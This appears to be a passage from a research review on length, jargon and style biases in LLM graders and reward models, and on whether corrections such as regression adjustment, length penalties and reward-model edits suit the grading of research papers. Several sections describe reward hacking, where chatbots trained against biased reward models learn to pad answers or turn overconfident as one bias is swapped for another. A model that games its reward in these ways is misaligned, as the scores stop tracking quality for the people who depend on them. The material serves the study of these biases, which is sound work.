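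Jargon is the closest match to the hard-to-read prose in the citation studies. In the paper's example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level rises from about 8 to about 30, probably a far bigger change than the rewrites of research papers made. The jargon version also has 16 words instead of 9, although the two were meant to be roughly equal in length.

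The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version much more often than people did. Their choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs, while random choices would differ in about half. The result for vagueness was similar. The vague answers made many broad statements where the originals made a few specific ones, and most of the questions were researchers' queries about language processing. A reward model with this weakness could favour an abstract that vaguely describes several contributions over one that reports a single clear result.

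The reward models' preference for jargon appears to have come from a slight tendency in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Across all five features, the average correlation with choices on the matched pairs was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The models had turned slight tendencies into clear preferences, even for features that people tended to dislike in isolation.

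The disagreement figures are somewhat inflated. People could call a tie, which the calculation counts as a vote against the exaggerated version, but the models almost always have to choose. The people who judged jargon were members of the public recruited online, and the questions were everyday ones. Specialists might prefer the technical version of an answer in their own field.

The evidence is weaker for LLM judges, which resemble research graders more closely than reward models do. The judges' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness, not jargon. They also chose flattering answers 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about 50% of the time. These results do not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that more complex language barely changed the scores of machine-learning papers. Bharadwaj and colleagues made a more extreme change to much shorter texts, and a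 judge comparing two versions side by side can choose one based on a difference too small to change a score out of 10.

### Essay graders

Student essays fall between chatbot answers and research papers, because they vary in length but are written under exam time limits. Researchers have moved from purpose-built scoring programs to general LLMs. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu, 2024) examines these LLMs. As with Project Essay Grade, a correlation between length and an LLM's scores would not by itself show bias, because human graders also favour longer essays.

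Padding experiments such as Walsh and Ivan's are more useful here. Adding a short stock sentence raised their LLM-based system's scores slightly, but adding a longer restatement of the scenario did not, so the system seems to have responded to the content of the added words rather than their number. This is harder to exploit than length, but students could still gain from a memorised sentence. The test used short answers about workplace situations, and a long, fluent digression in an essay could have a different effect.

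### What carries over to research grading

Chatbots used to grade research have usually been trained on human preferences, so a bias toward long or technical text could carry over from that training to grading. The matched-pair experiments make this plausible for abstracts but don't show how large the effect would be.

Length varies much less in abstracts than in chatbot answers. Expanding an answer from 64 words to 178 multiplies its length by 2.8, while a 250-word abstract is only 1.7 times as long as a 150-word one. On the logarithmic scale that Thelwall and Kurt used, the second difference is about half the first. Even a judge that clearly favours padded answers might therefore show only a small length effect on abstracts. Journal word limits also restrict how far authors can lengthen their abstracts to exploit such a preference.

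Because of those limits, the length of a published abstract partly indicates its journal and article type, which is why the same ChatGPT scores can rise with length in history and fall with it in clinical medicine. The answer experiments don't have this problem, because two answers to the same question share a topic and the researcher decides which one is longer. A preference of +0.40 for padded answers therefore cannot be converted into an expected correlation for abstracts.

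The parallel with chatbot answers is closer for research proposals and ideas, because they often have no fixed word limit and graders frequently compare them in pairs. Developers can also train an idea-writing model against a reward model such as those in *TIGER*. If that reward model gives slightly higher scores to longer or more technical proposals, training could amplify the bias, as it did with chatbot answers.

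## Whether controls for these features carry over to LLM graders

Researchers can remove the effect of length or style from a score using several methods from citation studies and chatbot research. Most of these methods remove everything in the score that correlates with the feature, including the part that reflects quality. Longer abstracts often belong to better studies, so controlling for length can turn a bias towards it into a bias against it. Researchers have tested few of these controls on research papers, and the one they have tested most, telling the grader to ignore style, has not worked.

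### Normalising by field and comparing within a journal

Citation studies divide each paper's citation count by the average for its field and year, and Thelwall and Kurt recommend normalising ChatGPT's scores in the same way. In all 26 fields they studied, articles from 2023 had a higher average score than articles from 2003, and the average rose in 101 of the 104 steps from one sampled year to the next. Biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics outscored every other field in every year, and veterinary science had the lowest scores. Normalising removes these differences on the assumption that they come from the grader and that average quality is the same in every field and year.

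The result of normalising by field depends on how broad the fields are. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) normalises citations within four broad panels, because Scopus classifies whole journals and can put a journal in a field that it only partly matches. Biochemistry and veterinary science both come under the REF's health and life sciences panel, so normalising ChatGPT's scores by panel would not remove the gap between their scores.

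Normalising scores by field also doesn't remove any reward for length within a field. Suppose that each score is s = βq + γx + f + e, where f is a fixed amount for the field and the other terms are as in the earlier equation for splitting the slope. Subtracting the field's average removes f but leaves γ unchanged. A single adjustment for all fields removes even less. Qin and colleagues found that differences between research areas persisted after they calibrated the LLMs' scores as a whole.

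Comparing papers within a journal also removes the effect of the journal's standing, so it was a good way to measure how much of the link between ChatGPT's scores and length came from journals. As a correction, it has the same gap, because it leaves γ in place. It also discards real differences in quality between journals. It doesn't suit a national evaluation, which has to compare papers from different journals, or research proposals, which have no journal.

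### Why regression adjustment can overcorrect

The usual statistical remedy is to regress the scores on length and keep what is left over. In the earlier example, the grader's score was 0.5q + 0.2x plus random variation, quality and length had a correlation of 0.3, and the slope of score on length was 0.35. Removing the whole slope gives

s − 0.35x = 0.5q + 0.2x − 0.35x = 0.5q − 0.15x

apart from the random variation. Take two papers of equal quality, one with an abstract two standard deviations longer. The original grader favoured the longer abstract by 0.4 points, and the adjusted score penalises it by 0.3.

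The adjusted score doesn't correlate with length, since 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.15 = 0, so anyone who tests for a correlation will conclude that the adjustment worked. But a fair grader's scores would still rise with length, because better papers in this example have longer abstracts.

Subtracting 0.2x correctly leaves 0.5q, but an analyst cannot get the 0.2 from scores and lengths alone. An experiment with content-preserving rewrites can estimate it, and so can a regression that includes a good enough measure of quality. With expert scores that correlate 0.8 with quality, the regression would estimate the spurious part as 0.26 instead of 0.2. With departmental averages that correlate only 0.2, the estimate would be 0.34, which is almost the whole slope.

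Even the right correction has a drawback. The table shows how closely each version of the score would follow quality if the original scores had a standard deviation of 1. The last column is for the case where authors have changed their abstracts so that length no longer indicates quality.

| Score | Correlation with quality, better papers have longer abstracts | Correlation with quality, length unrelated to quality |
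|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Minus 0.2x | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Minus 0.35x | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The unadjusted score is the most accurate as long as authors don't change their abstracts in response. The correct adjustment is slightly less accurate, but it treats equally good papers equally, and its accuracy doesn't depend on what authors do to their abstracts. Overcorrection is less accurate still and doesn't treat equally good papers equally.

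Using regression to adjust for abstract length could make scores less accurate in clinical medicine, where longer abstracts went with lower ChatGPT scores in the REF data. Removing that slope means adding marks for every extra word. If ChatGPT actually rewards length, and the slope is negative only because prestigious journals have short abstracts, the adjustment would increase the bias and encourage authors to pad their abstracts.

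Kousha and Thelwall consider a penalty for complex abstracts, but suggest that it could interfere undesirably with the evaluation and be hard to agree on. Their correlations also couldn't be used to set the size of the penalty. The penalty would have to differ between graders, since some favoured the more complex rewrites of machine-learning papers and others favoured the simpler ones.

### Length control in public rankings

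Chatbot rankings have used regression adjustment for longer. AlpacaEval has a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its developers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because people had shown similar biases in their data. The problem became clear when AlpacaEval turned into a public leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced an adjusted win rate, which in simplified form comes from the model

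P(chatbot beats baseline) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ + γ × difference in length))

where θ is the chatbot's strength. Setting the difference to zero gives the win rate expected if both answers were equally long.

Rankings based on human votes soon adopted the same idea. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, added answer length, headers and lists to its regression, and acknowledged that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis from the same ranking, reports coefficients of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headers. If these are per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than that of an equally strong model would win about 56% of the time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time, which is a much clearer confounder than length because a slow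 connection doesn't make an answer worse.

The French government's ranking, Compar:IA, applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested whether such adjustments bring the ranking closer to models' abilities. Using about 127,000 votes on 116 models, they compared three versions of the ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the 38 models they could match, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 for the raw ranking to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and to 0.635 after adjusting for formatting, length and language together.

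Overcorrection would produce that decline if stronger models tend to write longer and better-organised answers. The evidence is not decisive, because the difference between the raw and formatting-adjusted correlations could easily be chance, and GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium were not among the matched models. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which is sensible when nobody knows how much of the style effect is legitimate.

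This method requires many answers from each model, which are used to estimate the model's strength and then to check whether its longer answers do better. In the Compar:IA data, an answer whose sentences were one standard deviation longer had 23.7% higher odds of winning when the regression didn't include which model wrote it, but only 2.3% higher odds when it did. Most of the apparent preference for long sentences came from differences between models.

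A research paper is a single text, with no set of other texts of the same quality from which to estimate its strength. The closest equivalent is a set of rewrites of that paper. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) also points out that the adjustment changes the overall win rate but none of the individual verdicts. It could therefore help compare systems that each write hundreds of research proposals, but it can't be used to decide which of two proposals should get the grant.

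Even for comparing systems, the ranking can depend on how the analysis controls for length. *Pinned and Still Unstable* reports that, with Claude Haiku as the judge, Google's Flash-Lite model came out ahead of Flash when the analysis used only answers close in length to the baseline's, but behind Flash under a logistic adjustment for length.

### Balanced training data and length penalties

Developers can try to keep length out of a reward model by balancing its training data so that people prefer the longer answer in half of the pairs. This assumes that longer answers are no better on average. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60 of every 100 pairs, purely because longer answers are more often better. Dropping 20 of those 60 pairs at random gives an even split, but it also affects pairs of equally good answers. People chose the longer answer in half of those pairs, and removing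 a third of that half leaves the longer answer winning only 40% of the equally good pairs that remain. A reward model trained on this data would learn to score a longer answer ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41 points, below an equally good shorter one.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found reward models with a bias of this kind. For each school mathematics question, they prepared a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a long correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 and 477 words. A model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. An older reward model based on DeBERTa did better with the long version, but several recent models did worse with it. Overcorrection is a likely cause, because the recent models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference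 for wordy answers. The study did not test this by retraining the models without the curation.

Other corrections adjust the trained model's scores without changing the model. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each character. A locally fitted correction estimates the typical score at each length from answers of similar length and subtracts it, so it can handle a relationship that isn't a straight line. Both require a judgement about how much of the trend in score with length is bias, and the local fit treats all of it as bias.

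Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared these two corrections with their own, which fixes certain neurons at their median values. It selects the neurons whose activity most closely follows length, paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks or overlap with the question. The table gives the accuracy of two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, on pairs where the better answer has the richer style and on pairs where it has the plainer one.

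| Correction | FsfairX, richer answer better | FsfairX, plainer answer better | GRM, richer answer better | GRM, plainer answer better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.3% |
| Local fit | 59.6% | 80.1% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| Neuron edits | 89.0% | 49.0% | 86.2% | 47.6% |

A model unaffected by style should do about equally well in both situations. The local fit almost achieved this with GRM, but it overcorrected FsfairX, which went from favouring rich formatting to favouring plain text. Shinoda and colleagues present the neuron edits as avoiding this trade-off, but on this test the edits did so mainly by changing very little, and FsfairX remained as biased as before.

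The length penalty subtracted 0.001 points per character. At about seven characters a word, a 250-word abstract would lose 0.7 points more than a 150-word one. If the reward model didn't already have a length bias on abstracts, the penalty would make the longer of two equally good abstracts win only a third of the time.

Pooling can distort a local fit, as it does citation studies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) applied a published correction of this type to five reward models. On AlpacaEval questions, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. But among answers to the same question, the four newer models had negative correlations after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The fit had mixed differences between questions with differences between answers to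 the same question.

### Editing what the reward model responds to

Fein and colleagues tried a more targeted correction. A reward model first turns a text into a long list of numbers, h, and then calculates the score from it. They averaged h over wordy correct answers and over concise correct answers to the same questions, and took the difference as the direction p that represents wordiness. The correction removes that component:

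h′ = h − (p · h)p

If the last step is a weighted sum with weights w, the score falls by (w · p)(p · h), where w · p is how much wordiness raises the score and p · h is how strongly the model represents the text as wordy. This is close to subtracting 0.2x in the earlier example. The size of the correction depends on the model's weights and on pairs of answers that are both correct, so it need not include the legitimate link between length and quality.

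A correlation with length is a poor test of success, because it should fall when a correction removes a reward for wordiness and rise when it removes a penalty. In the DeBERTa model, which rewarded wordiness, the correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067 on a general benchmark. In one of the models that penalised wordiness, it rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, which Fein and colleagues consider acceptable, using a generous margin of five points.

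They also had each model choose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, while accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. For general questions, they built a new direction from general answers instead of reusing the one from mathematics. A version for research would similarly need matched pairs of concise and padded abstracts.

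The same method also reduced the reward models' penalty for expressed uncertainty, which resembles the hedging penalty in LLM reviews. Before the correction, adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A related test measured whether the models gave higher scores to answers whose stated confidence matched their correctness. For one model, the correlation in this test rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with the standard correction but fell to 0.01 with a correction 1.5 times as strong.

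In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) developed a system that learns separate edits to a reward model's final weights for length, formatting, confidence and other features, then applies the edits that seem to matter most for each new set of texts. Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks, compared with 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points for the better of two retraining methods.

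Those gains are hard to interpret because the benchmarks concentrate on cases where a superficial feature favors the wrong answer. A model that merely penalized long or formatted answers would also improve on them. With the local fit, FsfairX gained 30 points on these cases but lost 29 on cases where the feature favored the right answer. On the benchmark with the 18-point gain, accuracy rose from 33%, well below chance, to 51%, about chance.

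Better evidence comes from training chatbots with the edited reward model. One chatbot's answers grew from 274 words to 331 when it was trained with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. An LLM judge rated the chatbot trained with the edited model slightly higher for quality. A second chatbot also gave shorter answers when trained with the edited model than with the original, and the quality marks were almost the same.

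The way *BIASREDUCER* selects its edits would be a weakness for research papers. It ranks features partly by how strongly the scores vary with them, without any information about which texts are better. If scores rise with abstract length only because better papers have longer abstracts, it could still correct for length.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, instead built the separation into training. Their reward model splits its internal representation of a text into two parts and calculates the score from only one. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts that part to make the estimates worse until it contains little information about those preferences. The new reward model was 85.6% accurate on new types of mathematics problem, compared with 83.0% for a standard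 one. A language model trained with the new reward model solved 74.0% of familiar problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the standard reward model.

The rewards were also almost the same for preferred solutions of every length. That is a reasonable goal for mathematics, where a correct answer can be long or short, but it would be an overcorrection for abstracts if better studies need longer ones. Like ordinary training, the method cannot separate answers people chose for their length from longer answers they chose for their content, so a preference for length may remain.

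All these edits require access to a model's internals, so users cannot apply them to ChatGPT or Claude. They suit open models and reward models for research ideas, such as those in *TIGER*.

### When a correction shifts the pressure elsewhere

Removing one bias can strengthen another when a model trains against the corrected score, an effect that Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. An extension of the earlier formula for the growth in answer length shows how. Suppose a reward model gives weight to both length and expressed confidence. If both are normally distributed, training changes average confidence by

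(confidence weight × variance of confidence + length weight × covariance of the two) ÷ λ

where λ is again the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Longer answers often contain more hedging, so the covariance can be negative. With standard deviations of 1, a correlation of −0.5, both weights at 0.04 and λ at 0.04, confidence rises by 0.5 standard deviations. Setting the length weight to zero doubles the rise to 1, because the reward for length had been holding confidence down. Overcorrecting to −0.04 makes it 1.5.

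Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a small Llama model on a reward with a length penalty. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest level, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

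The experiment used one small model and one reward model, with four training runs at each setting. The highest penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens, roughly 20 times what Shinoda and colleagues used, although reward models have different scales. A simpler possible explanation for the loss of accuracy is that a model forced to be brief has less room for caveats and for working out the answer. The penalty did not change scores on multiple-choice questions or the model's tendency to give in to users.

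Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always separate a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. They construct four chatbots that end up different after training with the same corrected reward model, although the reward model's test results are identical for all four. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are. They also surveyed 30 published corrections. For 12, the papers reported better results after training but didn't check enough other features to rule out substitution. For another 13, the papers didn't measure quality after training. The other five corrections lowered quality in at least one setting. One of these was the correction by Fein and colleagues, although it improved results for four of five reward models.

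None of this affects a grader that ranks existing papers once, because nothing is adapting to its scores. It matters when developers train an idea-writing model against a reward model, and probably when authors learn which features raise a grader's scores. If a control removes the benefit of a longer abstract, an author can still write more confidently or claim more novelty, and LLM reviewers have given higher scores for both. In *LLM-REVal*, Li and colleagues raised review scores with polishing that changed several features at once, so correcting for one would leave the others.

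### Telling the grader to ignore style

Instructions are the easiest control to apply and can be used with any LLM grader. Kousha and Thelwall suggest telling ChatGPT to ignore language style, but did not test this. The evidence from machine-learning papers is discouraging. In their study of rhetoric, Li and colleagues used a strict prompt that lowered scores but did not make the graders less sensitive to wording. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed the prompt for their reviewers, every effect kept its direction and statistical significance.

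Qin and colleagues found that instructions can bring LLM scores closer to human scores while making the ranking worse, and the ranking matters more for selecting papers. Guidance written for area chairs, who oversee the reviewers at a conference, reduced the average error. Giving the LLMs examples of past scores and telling them to mark lower brought their average score closer to the reviewers', but their ranking of the papers then matched the reviewers' ranking less well.

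Chatbot studies have tried more elaborate instructions. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests a warning about a particular bias, and a second pass in which the judge looks for bias in its first verdict and reconsiders. For every bias except order, it measures success by how often the judge picks the right answer when the wrong one has the feature the bias favours. A judge that had become biased against long answers would pass that test. The most elaborate prompt in *Judging the Judges* left all five judges favouring padded answers.

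### Which controls suit research grading

Researchers have used normalisation and within-journal comparisons to study ChatGPT's scores for papers, and have tested instructions on LLM reviewers. The other controls in the table have been tried only on chatbot answers or not at all.

| Control | Ranking existing papers once | When writers or models adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising by field and year | Removes gaps between fields, leaves any reward for length | No protection |
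| Comparing within a journal | Good for diagnosis, discards real differences between journals | No protection |
| Removing the whole slope | Penalises length if better papers have longer abstracts | May reward padding in fields where the slope is negative |
| Subtracting an effect measured with rewrites | Fair, with a small loss of accuracy | Holds for that feature, others remain |
| Length-controlled win rates | Compare systems, not single papers | Reduce the gain from longer answers |
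| Balanced data, penalties and local fits | Can overcorrect | Can shift the pressure to other features |
| Edits to a reward model | Promising, but need open models and matched research texts | Kept chatbot answers shorter, other features need checking |
| Instructions to ignore style | Change score levels more than sensitivity | No protection |

Subtracting a measured effect is the best option for a closed model such as ChatGPT, and it would be easy to set up. Suppose researchers shorten 200 abstracts without removing any findings and have the grader score each version five times. If repeated scores vary by about half a point, as they did for most of the reviewers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough to tell an effect of 0.2 points from one of 0.35. The measurement would apply only to that grader,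 that field and length changes of about the size tested, so researchers would have to repeat it whenever the model changed.
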